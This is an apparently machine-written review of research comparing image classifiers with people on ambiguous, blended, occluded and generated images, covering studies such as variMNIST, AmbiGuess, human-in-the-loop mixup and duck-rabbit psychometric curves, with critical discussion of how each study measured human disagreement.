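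The results also support the criticism of shape bias. Training on altered textures, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score, so a network can stop using texture without getting better at using shape. This fits the earlier finding by Dunn and colleagues that adversarial training made networks easier to fool with changes to large features.

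The anagram score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with other abilities. Its correlation with a measure of how much a network relies on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. For accuracy on noisy images, the correlations were 0.81 for the anagram score and 0.62 for shape bias.

A network might pass by using only the joins between pieces, which change when the pieces move. BagNet's low score is evidence against this, because its small patches can straddle a join. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network that processes two whole neighbouring pieces together might still detect an ear or a paw that BagNet would miss.

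An experiment on DINOv2 gives more direct evidence. The model divides a picture into small patches, and each patch draws on information from the others. When Doshi and colleagues limited this exchange in the middle layers to patches within one or two steps of each other, the anagram score fell sharply. Limiting it to more distant patches made little difference, so DINOv2 evidently uses the arrangement of widely separated parts.

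The test does not show how much of the difference between networks is due to the style of the pictures. All of the pictures are imitation paintings in black on grey, and networks trained on large web collections have probably been exposed to many more paintings than networks trained on labelled photographs. Doshi and colleagues do not report how well each network recognises ordinary generated paintings of the same nine animals, so the ordinary ViT's low score could be due to unfamiliarity with paintings rather than a weakness in handling shape.

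With that control, anagrams would be fairer tests than most hybrids. Each arrangement is meant to show one animal, so when people agree that they see that animal, a classifier that names the other is wrong. When people disagree about a true hybrid, a classifier should reasonably divide its score between the two classes. A score near 1 for one class suggests that the classifier neglects the features of the other.

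### Blends and the point where the answer changes

A good blend has no conflicting features for a classifier to choose between. Its value comes from being part of a series. If a tester gradually closes the open side of a 3 until it becomes an 8, both people and the classifier will switch from "3" to "8" at some point. If people switch when the gap is half closed but the classifier switches when it is 30% closed, the classifier disagrees with people about every image in between. The tester knows how each image was mixed, but has to ask people to find out where their answers change.

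Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, collected such judgments for a very simple kind of mixture. Mixup is a training method that averages the pixels of two images and gives the result a label in the same proportions:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda) x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2$$

With $\lambda = 0.75$, a blend of three quarters dog image and one quarter aeroplane image gets a label of 75% dog and 25% aeroplane. Collins and colleagues asked whether people would agree with such labels.

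For 249 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, 70 people chose from 11 mixtures, in steps of 10%, the one they thought others would see as half one class and half the other. On average, they chose the true midpoint. But for 101 of the pairs, the choices differed from it by at least 15 percentage points in at least one version of the experiment. This happened in every version for only nine pairs. Nine is the safer estimate of real disagreement, since random variation in a single version can put a pair among the 101.

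Another 81 people estimated the proportions in 2,070 mixtures. The typical estimate for an even mixture was again about even. Away from the midpoint, the estimates followed a roughly S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, which Collins and colleagues connect with earlier research on how people perceive categories. Their average confidence was 0.63 for even mixtures and 0.79 for mixtures of 90% and 10%.

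The averages conceal some very large exceptions:

| Mixture | True proportions | People's average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bird and cat | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% |
| Car and bird | 50% / 50% | 87% / 13% |
| Dog and aeroplane | 25% / 75% | 42% / 58% |

A classifier that gave the bird and cat mixture 0.5 for each class would match the mixing formula exactly, but people saw almost nothing except the bird. Matching the mixing proportions therefore doesn't show that a classifier is well calibrated. The result would be especially misleading for a network trained with mixup, because mixup trains it to output those proportions.

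These judgments aren't response distributions, though. An estimate that a picture is 87% car doesn't mean that 87% of people would label it "car", because everyone might give that label to a picture they considered 60% car. People also knew which two classes were in the mixture, so they didn't have to recognise anything. In a small additional study, eight people could spread their answers over all ten classes, and they sometimes gave weight to classes that were in neither original, as they did for a mixture of a horse and a ship. Telling people the two classes hides such answers, much as a forced choice does.

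Collins and colleagues trained networks on the mixtures and compared their outputs with human labels for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The average cross-entropy, for which lower is better, was 1.65 with mixup's labels. Surprisingly, it was higher, at 1.78, with people's estimated proportions, perhaps partly because those proportions were never probabilities. It fell to 1.48 when the labels also took account of how uncertain people were. However, the main comparison doesn't include mixup's labels softened by the same amount, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from people's uncertainty in particular.

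Averaging pixels is also a crude way to make a blend. The result has two faint outlines on top of each other, whereas a true blend has one outline between those of the two classes. People could therefore respond to these mixtures partly as they would to hybrids. Collins and colleagues suggest using their data to compare classifiers with people, but they didn't test classifiers on the mixtures. Hu and colleagues' series of images from duck to rabbit comes closer to a true blend.

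In a series of blends from one class to another, a reasonable classifier's scores change at about the same place as people's answers, and about as gradually. It would be a weakness if the classifier jumped from 0.99 for one class to 0.99 for the other between two pictures that both divide people, or if it gave a high score to a class that nobody sees. A difference between a score and the generator's mixing proportions is not by itself evidence of a fault.

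### Occluded objects and the use of context

When the identifying parts of an object are hidden, a good classifier should still use the rest of the picture. Suppose a fence hides an animal's head and there is a pond behind it. If ducks appear near ponds four times as often as rabbits do, the odds are 4 to 1 for duck, and the duck score should be 0.8. The classifier relies too much on context if it treats the pond as 100 to 1 evidence for duck, or if it still answers "duck" when a rabbit's ears are clearly visible. If the ears favor rabbit by 20 to 1, the combined odds of duck to rabbit are 4 to 20, and the duck score should be about 0.17.

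Occlusion tests need a human baseline to show how much information is left in the image. LAION-C has one for its photographs covered with geometric shapes. The best models beat people on these photographs, and Li and colleagues suspect they did so by using the visible background. If so, this helped in the test but could cause mistakes when an object appears in an unusual setting, such as a boat in a living room.

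There is less evidence about objects that a generator has inserted into a scene. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. GPT-4V suggested what to add to existing test images and where, and an image editor painted the objects in. Another model, InternVL-2, then checked whether the original answer was still correct. If it wasn't, the system tried again, up to five times, and used the unedited image if every attempt failed.

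On SEEDBench, a set of questions about pictures, adding an object reduced the accuracy of nine models by 4.5 to 6.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.9%. Removing an irrelevant object made little difference. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

Some added objects made the question hard or impossible to answer. In one picture, the question required comparing the sizes of the animals, but an added laptop covered most of a cat. The edit would be to blame for a wrong answer there, and the best response would be that the picture doesn't show enough to decide. Before InternVL-2 filtered the images, people judged that the original answer still held for only 81% to 84% of the images with an added object. After filtering, the average was 96%, but that figure also includes images edited in other ways.

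If 4% of the images with added objects were still faulty, they could account for up to four of the 6.7 points that GPT-4o lost. The rest of the loss probably comes more from distraction than occlusion, because the filter was supposed to remove pictures in which the new object hid something important. In one example, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer after the editor added a bright red sofa. The people in this study saw the original picture and the correct answer, and only had to say whether the answer still applied. Their approval shows that most of the questions were fair, but not how accurately people would answer them from the edited pictures alone.

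### Stop signs without their usual features

A generator can also remove the features that identify an object instead of covering them. Sato, Yue and colleagues did this with stop signs in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*. Their prompts contained the words "stop sign" but asked for the wrong shape, colour, wording or pattern, as in "square stop sign" or "blue stop sign". They generated 50 images for each of the 16 combinations with each of three diffusion models.

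They then ran five object detectors on the images. A detector finds and labels objects in a picture, but it can also report nothing, so it never has to choose a class for an unfamiliar sign. They counted a stop sign as detected if the detector's confidence was at least 0.5. Separately, 82 people answered yes or no when asked whether a picture contained a stop sign. The table gives the results for DeepFloyd IF, the diffusion model whose images the detectors recognised most often.

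| Feature changed in the prompt | Detectors that found a stop sign (average) | People who saw a stop sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 56% |
| Shape | 66% | 19% |
| Colour | 88% | 11% |
| Wording | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern | 82% | 25% |
| All of these | 32% | 8% |

The gap between the two columns is very large, but they cover different sets of pictures. The detectors' figures are for all 50 images for each prompt, while people saw only three per prompt, all of which had fooled at least one detector. People were also surprisingly reluctant to say yes, and only 65% of their answers recognised a stop sign in real photographs of one. The human figures are therefore too low to take at face value, but general reluctance can't explain a fall from 56% to 7%.

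Whether the detectors were wrong depends on what had changed. If a red octagon reads "hello", people may rightly say it isn't a stop sign, but slowing down for it would still be sensible. Ignoring the wording is a real weakness in a detector, because the word tells people what the sign means, but the mistake may not matter much on the road. A confident detection is harder to defend in images where the shape, colour, wording and pattern have all gone. Only some detectors have this fault, and the 32% average combines very different results. YOLOv3 still found stop signs in 60% of those images, while YOLOv5 found them in none.

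Sato and colleagues also printed 11 of the images and showed them to the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for eight. The team had chosen images that the detectors were especially confident about, and they found the effect was less reliable at other distances. Eight out of 11 therefore isn't an estimate of how often the car would make this mistake in traffic.

Classifiers may still recognise generated stop signs with every feature changed because diffusion models add patterns that people can't perceive but networks associate with stop signs. A test of this explanation compared a classifier trained normally with one trained on images altered to remove such patterns. Both recognised 93% of the stop signs from ordinary prompts. For signs with every feature changed, the normal classifier still answered "stop sign" for 78% and the other for 61%. The difference supports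 the explanation, but hidden patterns seem to be only part of it, because most of the effect remained in the classifier trained to ignore them.

Context could explain some of the rest. A generator asked for a "blue stop sign" will probably put it on a pole beside a road, where real stop signs usually are. To check whether the detector relies on this setting, a tester could replace the sign with a blank board and keep the background. If the detector still reported a stop sign, it would be relying on the road and the pole. If it didn't, the original detection must have depended on something on the sign itself.

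## Whether a classifier and people are uncertain about the same images

Many of the methods described so far, including AmbiGAN, produce images that are hard for classifiers to assign to one of two classes. Testers often assume that people will be uncertain about the same images, which would let them make ambiguous images in bulk without human judges. If the assumption is wrong, a test may penalize a classifier for being confident about an image that is clear to people.

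A classifier may be uncertain about an image that everyone reads the same way, or confident about an image that people disagree on. A study that tests for only one of these mismatches can miss the other.

### Early signs of a mismatch

In *Evolving Ambiguous Images*, Machado, Vinhas and colleagues (2015) tried to produce pictures that look like a face and a flower at once. Each picture began as a random formula that turned a pixel's position into a brightness. A program scored 100 pictures, combined and altered the formulas of the best ones, and repeated this for 1,000 generations. The scores came from two detectors, one for faces and one for flowers. Each detector put part of a picture through a series of checks, and a picture scored higher the more checks it passed and the more easily it passed them. In the strictest version, the detectors looked only for objects at least 90 pixels wide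 in a picture 128 pixels wide, so any face and flower had to overlap.

In 76.6% of the 30 runs, the detectors found a face and a flower in the same place. Machado and colleagues could not see both objects in most of the resulting pictures, although they present this as their own opinion. In a shorter account of the same work, they report that allowing smaller objects gave pictures that people could more easily see both ways. The detectors are long out of date, but any search that rewards only a detector's response will keep pictures that get that response, whether or not people recognise anything in them.

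Weiss and colleagues picked out only 18 (6%) of the 300 most uncertain MNIST test digits as possibly ambiguous, and they call only a few of those clearly ambiguous. This also suggests that a classifier can be uncertain about images that people don't find ambiguous.

This count doesn't show how often the classifier is unsure about ambiguous digits, because nobody searched the other 9,700 for them. If the test set contained 20 ambiguous digits and 18 of them were among the 300, the classifier would have been unsure about 90% of the ambiguous digits, even though only 6% of the 300 were ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues think ambiguous images probably lie near a good classifier's decision boundary, because softmax scores were good at picking out the ambiguous images they generated.

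### Ordinary photographs

Studies of ordinary photographs give a baseline for the generated images. Singh and Pakrashi compared eight networks with people on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of small grey photographs of faces in which up to ten people labelled the emotion in each. For every image, they calculated the entropy of people's votes and of each network's scores. They measured the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.35 for CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 for FER+.

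They also report that on 50.4% of CIFAR-10H images, the eight networks all gave the same answer but people disagreed. The mismatch is less serious than this figure suggests, because a single mistake among about 50 judges counts as disagreement. Such mistakes also lower the correlation, because most of these photographs are clear and their order by human entropy depends partly on which ones someone happened to mislabel.

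But slips can't fully explain why the networks and people differ in which images they are uncertain about. The networks all agreed with each other on 93% of the images that people were unanimous about and on 78% of the others, so agreement among networks is a weak sign of whether people agree.

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, found similarly weak Pearson correlations. With standard training, the correlation was 0.22 for CIFAR-10H and 0.34 for ImageNet-16H, which contains photographs with added noise. Both results were statistically significant, so "weak" is more accurate than the paper's conclusion that there is no correlation. For CIFAR-N, another set of labels for CIFAR photographs, the correlation was 0.003. CIFAR-N has only about four to six answers per image, but so does ImageNet-16H, so the small number of answers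 can't fully explain the lower correlation.

When Mendes and colleagues trained the networks on people's label distributions, the correlations rose to 0.34, 0.47 and 0.09, respectively. Part of the mismatch therefore seems to come from training on a single label per image.

### Digits from classifiers' boundaries

variMNIST, a collection of 19,943 digits by Wei and colleagues, is the largest direct test with generated images. They used five classifiers, from logistic regression to a Vision Transformer, to steer a diffusion model towards pairs of digits. For the pair 3 and 7, uncertainty guidance pushes one classifier towards giving each digit a probability of 0.5. This guidance uses a cross-entropy penalty, which is 0.69 at that point and 1.20 when the classifier gives one digit 0.9 and the other 0.1. Controversial guidance pushes one classifier towards 3 and another towards 7.

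Half of the images came from each method. Wei and colleagues kept an uncertainty image only if its top two scores were both above 0.4, and a controversial image only if each of the two classifiers gave its intended digit a score above 0.9. The controversial images are therefore not on the boundary of either classifier used to make them. People still disagreed about them more often than about the uncertainty images, so confident disagreement between two classifiers may predict human disagreement better than one classifier's uncertainty does.

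Before the main experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to make sure that the images were digits at all. They asked people "Is this image a digit?" about nearly 20,000 generated images and kept the answers of 276 participants. They then trained a small network to predict the share who would say yes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the real shares. While the diffusion model was generating new images, this network added the penalty

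$$\max\left((1-s)^2,\ 0.5\right)$$

where $s$ is the predicted share. As printed, the penalty is constant once $s$ exceeds 0.29, so it stops improving an image that most people would still not call a digit. A later filter did more, by rejecting any image with a predicted share of 0.5 or less. But an image could pass even if almost half of the people asked would say it wasn't a digit, and the judges in the main experiment had to choose a digit anyway.

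Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people for that experiment to identify 500 images each. Ten of the 500 were ordinary MNIST digits, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of these right, which left 246 people and 116,715 answers. By the rule given earlier, an image was a "success" if the two target digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. An image that met only the 80% condition was a "bias", and one that didn't meet it was a "failure". Successes and biases together made up close to 80% of the images.

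Only successes are evidence of ambiguity, and the success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images were successes for each of the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9. Fewer than 3% were successes for each of the pairs 7 and 8, 2 and 9, and 1 and 8. All these images had passed the same filters, so a classifier can easily be uncertain between a 7 and an 8 when people are not.

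When two classifiers disagreed, people agreed with some classifiers more often than others. Nearly 60% of the time, they chose the digit that the image was designed to make VGG or CORnet choose, compared with about 20% for logistic regression. People probably found many of the controversial images clear, and one of the classifiers was wrong.

### How far to trust the human answers

One dissenter among about six judges is enough to meet the 10% rule, so some clear images will count as successes. If 5% of all people would choose the less popular target and the rest would choose the other, the image should count as a bias. But there is a 26% chance ($1 - 0.95^6$) that at least one of six judges will choose the less popular target, which would make the image count as a success. Conversely, some ambiguous images will count as biases. If 20% of people would choose the less popular target, there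 is a 26% chance that none of the six judges will.

The experiment also had no comparable set of ordinary digits, so it doesn't show how much the guidance increased disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues provide a rough comparison from a different generator. They asked people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, again with about six people per image. The answers varied for 80.5% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images and 39.6% of the ordinary MNIST digits. Generated mixtures evidently divide people more often, but some variation among six people is common even for ordinary handwriting.

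Response times reported by Wei and colleagues suggest that the disagreement in variMNIST isn't just carelessness. People took longer over images that divided the judges, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between response time and entropy. Accidental key presses shouldn't take longer.

The disagreement was also partly predictable. Wei and colleagues trained a separate network on each person's answers, and for 241 of the 246 people it predicted that person's answers better than a network trained on the whole group. In a further experiment with 18 people, they used the personal networks to generate digits that two particular people should read differently. When the two people chose different targets, their answers matched the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than for the original images. So people don't all share one boundary that a classifier could match.

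### What training on human answers changed

Before VGG was trained on any human answers to these images, the entropy of its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the entropy of people's answers. After it was trained on a mixture of MNIST and variMNIST, with people's answers as the labels, the correlation was 0.74. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to tell from an image's features whether people will disagree about it. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the way the images were selected may have lowered the first correlation.

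VGG was used to make 5,983 of the 19,943 images. For 1,996 of these, the filter required two of VGG's scores to be above 0.4, so its entropy was at least 0.97 bits, the value for scores of 0.6 and 0.4. For the other 3,987, the controversial images, VGG's top score had to be above 0.9, which kept its entropy below 0.79 bits. Much of the variation in VGG's uncertainty therefore came from how the images were made. Controversial images divided people more often overall. If that was also true of the images made with VGG, VGG was more confident about the group that people disagreed on more. This would lower the correlation between its uncertainty and people's, and could make it negative for these 5,983 images.

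The filters didn't limit VGG's scores for the other 70% of the images, so selection may not explain all of the low correlation. But 0.08 shouldn't be used to estimate how well VGG's uncertainty matches people's on digits in general. The filters' limits also no longer applied to VGG's scores after training, so some of the rise to 0.74 may come from removing the selection effect. A fairer test would use images chosen without using VGG to compare its scores before and after training.

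The 0.74 could also be too high because of how Wei and colleagues split the data. They kept 20% for validation. If they split the answers rather than the images, VGG would have trained on some people's answers to the same images they later tested it on.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with facial expressions in 2025, this time with Haotian Deng as first author. They used a diffusion model to make 1,678 faces intended to mix two of six emotions, such as anger and fear. The 100 participants saw each face they were shown for 200 milliseconds and chose one emotion. The researchers kept the data from 66 participants, which came to 22,450 answers, or about 13 per face.

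The rule for a success was stricter. The two target emotions together had to get more than 60% of the answers, and each had to get more than 25%. With 13 answers, at least four people had to choose the less popular target, so one dissenter couldn't turn a clear face into a success. Successes and biases again made up nearly 80% of the images.

It is less certain that these faces were on a classifier's boundary. The printed loss multiplies the classifier's scores by the target distribution. Summed over the emotions, with a target of one half for anger and one half for fear, it becomes

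$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(\text{anger} \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(\text{fear} \mid x)$$

Unlike the loss for the digits, the loss for the faces does not favor equal values for the two emotions. A face with 0.5 for anger and 0.5 for fear gets a loss of −0.5, and so does a face with 1 for anger and 0 for fear. A filter then kept faces whose activations for both emotions were in the top quarter of those for ordinary photographs, but one activation could still be much higher than the other.

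The rank correlations from these experiments and from the ordinary photographs were as follows.

| Images | Networks | Trained on single labels | Then trained on individual people's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles | Eight networks | 0.24 to 0.35 | Not tested |
| Ordinary faces | Eight networks | 0.41 to 0.55 | Not tested |
| Generated digits | VGG | 0.08 | 0.74 |
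| Generated faces | DAN, an emotion classifier | 0.26 | 0.85 |

Before the extra training, the generated digits have the lowest correlation in the table, and the generated faces have a lower one than ordinary faces. We would expect this if choosing images by a classifier's scores weakens the correlation, but the table isn't proof, because the networks and tasks also differ. People may also disagree about the generated faces for reasons other than the guidance, since they often disagree about ordinary faces. In FER+, the judges were divided on 72% of the test photographs.

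### Where answers change from duck to rabbit

Hu and colleagues mixed CLIP's codes for the texts "a duck" and "a rabbit", with $\alpha$ as the rabbit's share of the mixture. They didn't choose images by any ImageNet classifier's scores, which avoids the selection problem in variMNIST.

Stable Diffusion made ten images for each combination of five values of $\alpha$, from 0.3 to 0.7, and six guidance scales, from 2.5 to 15. A higher guidance scale makes the image follow the mixed code more closely. Nineteen people saw each of the 300 images for half a second and answered "duck" or "rabbit".

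The share of "rabbit" answers should rise as $\alpha$ increases. Hu and colleagues described the rise with a psychometric function, an S-shaped curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to people's answers:

$$P(\text{rabbit} \mid \alpha) = \lambda + (1-2\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha - \text{PSE})}}$$

The PSE, or point of subjective equality, is the mixture at which people give the two answers equally often. The steepness depends on $\beta$, while $\lambda$ allows for occasional wrong answers even to obvious pictures. At the PSE, the slope is $(1-2\lambda)\beta/4$. If the PSE is 0.4, $\beta$ is 20 and $\lambda$ is 0, people answer "rabbit" 50% of the time at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 88% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the slope at the PSE is 5.

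Hu and colleagues fitted the same curve to eight ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they averaged a classifier's scores over two duck classes and over three rabbit classes, then rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. They used the rescaled rabbit average as the probability of answering "rabbit" and drew random answers from it to simulate 19 participants. Bias is the point of subjective equality (PSE) minus 0.5, so a negative value means answers switch to "rabbit" while the mixed code is still mostly duck. They repeated the whole experiment with 20 other people, using elephants and rabbits. The table shows the bias for people and the range across the eight classifiers.

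| Guidance scale | Duck–rabbit, people | Duck–rabbit, classifiers | Elephant–rabbit, people | Elephant–rabbit, classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | −0.006 | −0.138 to −0.073 | 0.026 | −0.009 to 0.031 |
| 5 | −0.022 | −0.111 to −0.069 | −0.006 | −0.035 to 0.012 |
| 7.5 | −0.020 | −0.101 to −0.045 | 0.001 | −0.039 to 0.023 |
| 10 | −0.031 | −0.090 to −0.059 | −0.006 | −0.035 to 0.027 |
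| 12.5 | −0.011 | −0.074 to −0.045 | −0.019 | −0.061 to 0.029 |
| 15 | −0.015 | −0.070 to −0.036 | 0.013 | −0.054 to 0.006 |

For ducks and rabbits, every classifier was more biased than people at every guidance scale. In the replication, people were less biased in 37 of the 48 comparisons, but at a guidance scale of 2.5 they were more biased than seven of the eight classifiers. The paper's summary, that people were again less biased, makes the replication sound more consistent than it was.

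Zero is the midpoint between two of CLIP's text codes, but the resulting picture may not be half duck and half rabbit. A classifier with a bias of −0.1 may disagree with people, but the bias alone doesn't show that the classifier is wrong. The difference between the classifier's point of subjective equality (PSE) and people's is more informative because it doesn't depend on where zero is placed.

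At a guidance scale of 2.5, ResNet-50 was evenly divided between "duck" and "rabbit" at a mixture of 0.40. The published PSE and slope for people, ignoring $\lambda$, imply that they would answer "rabbit" to such images about 19% of the time. At a scale of 15, the same calculation gives 21%. On average, people would therefore favour "duck" by about four to one for images at this classifier's boundary.

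An average can be the same for ambiguous images as for a mixture of clear ones. Each point on a person's curve combines that person's answers to ten images. If everyone saw a duck in the same five images and a rabbit in the other five, each person's point would be at 50%, although none of the images was ambiguous. Testing whether classifiers and people are unsure about the same images would require comparing their responses image by image.

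The classifiers' curves also depend on how Hu and colleagues converted scores into answers. If a classifier gives "teapot" a score of 0.95, the three rabbit classes 0.01 each and the two duck classes 0.005 each, it counts as 67% sure of a rabbit after rescaling. People also had to choose one of the two animals, so the curves for people and classifiers don't show how many pictures looked like neither animal.

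The choice of classes may have contributed to the rabbit bias. The duck classes cover only the drake and the red-breasted merganser, so a classifier might give most of its score for a goose-like duck to ImageNet's separate goose class. The rescaling would ignore that score and make the picture seem more like a rabbit. This could help explain why the bias was smaller with elephants, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it. When they tested the eight classifiers on 120 images made from the unmixed texts, each got at least 119 right, so a general inability to tell generated ducks from rabbits can't explain the bias.

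The classifiers' slopes were generally steeper than people's, at up to 9.2 compared with 3.9 to 6.8. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because five of the six duck–rabbit slopes for people lie above their published 95% intervals. A steeper slope could also come from overconfidence alone, because dividing a classifier's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 would make its simulated answers change more gradually without necessarily moving the point where they switch.

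### Using boundary images that people find clear

The evidence supports using a classifier's uncertainty, or a disagreement between classifiers, to find images that might be ambiguous, but not to call them ambiguous without asking people. Fewer than 3% of the generated digits between 7 and 8 divided people, even under a lenient rule. Training on human answers can bring a network's uncertainty much closer to people's, so the mismatch isn't a fixed property of neural networks. Most of this evidence comes from small or older classifiers, and Hu and colleagues leave vision-language models for future work.

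An image on a classifier's decision boundary can be useful even if everyone finds it clear. Weiss and colleagues point out that if the boundary runs outside the region of ambiguous images, the classifier must be wrong about the clear images between the boundary and that region. Suppose a classifier gives 7 and 8 equal scores for a picture that everyone reads as a 7. A slight change could make the classifier answer "8" while people still see a 7, which would be a mistake even on the strict view that only clear images count. The tester would have to generate the changed picture and show it to people to confirm this.

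## How to tell an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one

A generated digit halfway between a 3 and a 5 is both ambiguous and off-distribution for a classifier trained only on real handwriting. Ambiguity would explain a label of 3 or 5, or similar probabilities for both, but not a label of 8. An 8 could come from blurred pen strokes that real digits don't have, or from a mixture of features absent from the training data, and the error alone isn't enough to tell which.

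A classifier may fail on a generated image because the image is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. Depending on the image, a tester can separate these causes by training the classifier on the ambiguous images so that they become familiar, or by looking for the same failure in real photographs.

### How AmbiGuess makes ambiguous images

Weiss and colleagues designed AmbiGuess so that neither the classifier under test nor any measure of uncertainty would influence which images it makes. Its autoencoder for each pair of classes compresses an image to two numbers, so every image is a point on a plane. Ordinary training could leave the two classes side by side, so AmbiGuess adds a discriminator, as in a GAN, to force them apart. The researchers choose a target distribution for each class. Their example is a normal distribution centred on (−3, 0) for one class and another centred on (3, 0)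 for the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder learn to copy the images more accurately.
2. The discriminator learns to tell the codes of real images from random points drawn from the target distributions.
3. The encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator mistakes for those random points.

After training, the 3s form one cluster and the 5s another, with few real images between them. The decoder can still turn a point in the gap into an image, which often has features of both digits.

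The discriminator also supplies the label. It rates how well a point fits each of the two classes, and AmbiGuess rescales the ratings to add up to 1, so 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4.

To choose points, AmbiGuess lays a grid over the area between the clusters, labels the centre of each cell and discards the cells whose two probabilities are too far apart. Large parts of the plane decode to nearly identical pictures, so AmbiGuess favours cells where a small step changes the picture a lot. It then draws a random point within a chosen cell, decodes it and checks the label again. The two probabilities may differ by at most 0.25 for test images and 0.4 for training images, which permits splits of up to 62.5/37.5 and 70/30.

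Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of classes and dropped the badly trained ones. They made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

The labels are less meaningful than their precision suggests. If they followed the example distributions exactly, a point at horizontal position $h$ would have log odds of

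$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right-hand class})}{P(\text{left-hand class})} = 6h$$

A split of 62.5/37.5 has log odds of 0.51, so test images would come from a strip 0.17 wide in a gap 6 wide. With centres at −2 and 2, the log odds would be $4h$ and the strip would be 0.26 wide. A label therefore depends on where the researchers put the clusters, and the calculation does not include how people read the picture. The real discriminator only approximates these odds, and it has had little training between the clusters because the method deliberately clears that area.

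### Training on ambiguous images as a control

Weiss and colleagues trained four kinds of network twice, once on ordinary images alone and once on both ordinary and ambiguous images. Including ambiguous images in training makes the ambiguous test images familiar without making them less ambiguous. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, going from 97.4% to 97.0% for digits and staying at 88.4% for clothing.

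The table shows the results on ambiguous test images, averaged over the four networks. Top-1 accuracy is how often the network's top prediction matches the label, and top-2 accuracy is how often the label is among its top two predictions. Top-pair accuracy is how often those two predictions are exactly the two classes that AmbiGuess was set to mix.

| Test images | Training images | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair |
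| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous digits | Ordinary only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Ambiguous digits | Ordinary and ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Ambiguous clothing | Ordinary only | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Ambiguous clothing | Ordinary and ambiguous | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Top-1 accuracy is a poor guide to whether an image is ambiguous or unfamiliar, because even a perfect classifier can do little better than guess between two nearly equal classes. Top-2 accuracy is more useful because ambiguity alone shouldn't lower it. If an image is split between 3 and 5, that ambiguity shouldn't make a classifier rank 8 above either of them.

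Without the extra training, the networks' first choice was wrong for 58% of the digits. For 36% of all the digits, the label wasn't among the first two choices. Ambiguity therefore can't explain at least 62% of the errors (36 out of 58). After the extra training, the same calculation gives about 4%. For clothing, the figures are 75% without the extra training and 12% with it. A tester who used only the networks without the extra training and attributed every error to ambiguity would have been wrong about most of them.

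The more elaborate networks had the most trouble with unfamiliar digits. DenseNet got 99% of ordinary digits right, but its top-2 accuracy on ambiguous ones was 0.53, compared with 0.73 for a simple convolutional network that was equally good on ordinary digits. DenseNet's softmax scores for the ambiguous digits had an average entropy of only 0.31, so it was often confidently wrong. After the extra training, its top-2 accuracy rounded to 1.00 and its entropy was 0.96. If the entropies are in bits, as the values suggest, 0.96 is within the range the labels allow, which is 0.95 to 1 bit.

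Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, made a similar comparison with noisy and blurred digits instead of ambiguous ones. They generated digits with StyleGAN2 and made them step by step less like the digits that were easy for a classifier. A classifier trained on clean digits lost accuracy faster than one trained on noisy and blurred digits. Both were tested on the same kinds of corruption, so the difference is good evidence that unfamiliarity affected accuracy.

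### What the extra training teaches

The size of the improvement in the AmbiGuess experiment is harder to interpret, because the extra training both makes the images familiar and teaches the network how AmbiGuess labels them. Weiss and colleagues show a digit that most people would call a clear 0, but a barely visible line inside it led the discriminator to give 1 a high probability as well. A network could learn to label a 0 with a faint line inside it as "0 or 1". This would raise its top-pair accuracy, even though its original answer of 0 was right.

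Generated images that fail to be ambiguous may be rare. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 random images from each dataset and considered only a few of the digits clearly unambiguous or invalid. But they knew which classes each image was supposed to mix, and they say that knowing this helps them interpret one near-invalid mixture of 1 and 4. They did not test the images with independent judges and leave that to future work.

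It is more doubtful that the clothing images are ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues say that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most of the Fashion-MNIST classes, and most of their mixtures look like one item laid over another. A few are more convincing, such as a shape that could be a shoe or a bag because the tip of the shoe and the corners of the bag have faded. In others, one item dominates, as in a picture that most people would call an ankle boot. A network that learns to answer "boot or something else" for that picture has learned what the generator was meant to produce, rather than what the picture shows.

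The network might also learn to divide its scores whenever an image has AmbiGuess's style. *HumblePRM* (2026) describes a precaution against this in a project to make vision-language models abstain when a picture is ambiguous. The researchers rotated among three models to generate photorealistic ambiguous images, so that no single model's look would go with the "ambiguous" label. But rotation wouldn't be enough if all the clear images were photographs, because You and colleagues found that a network can learn to tell photographs from the output of several generators.

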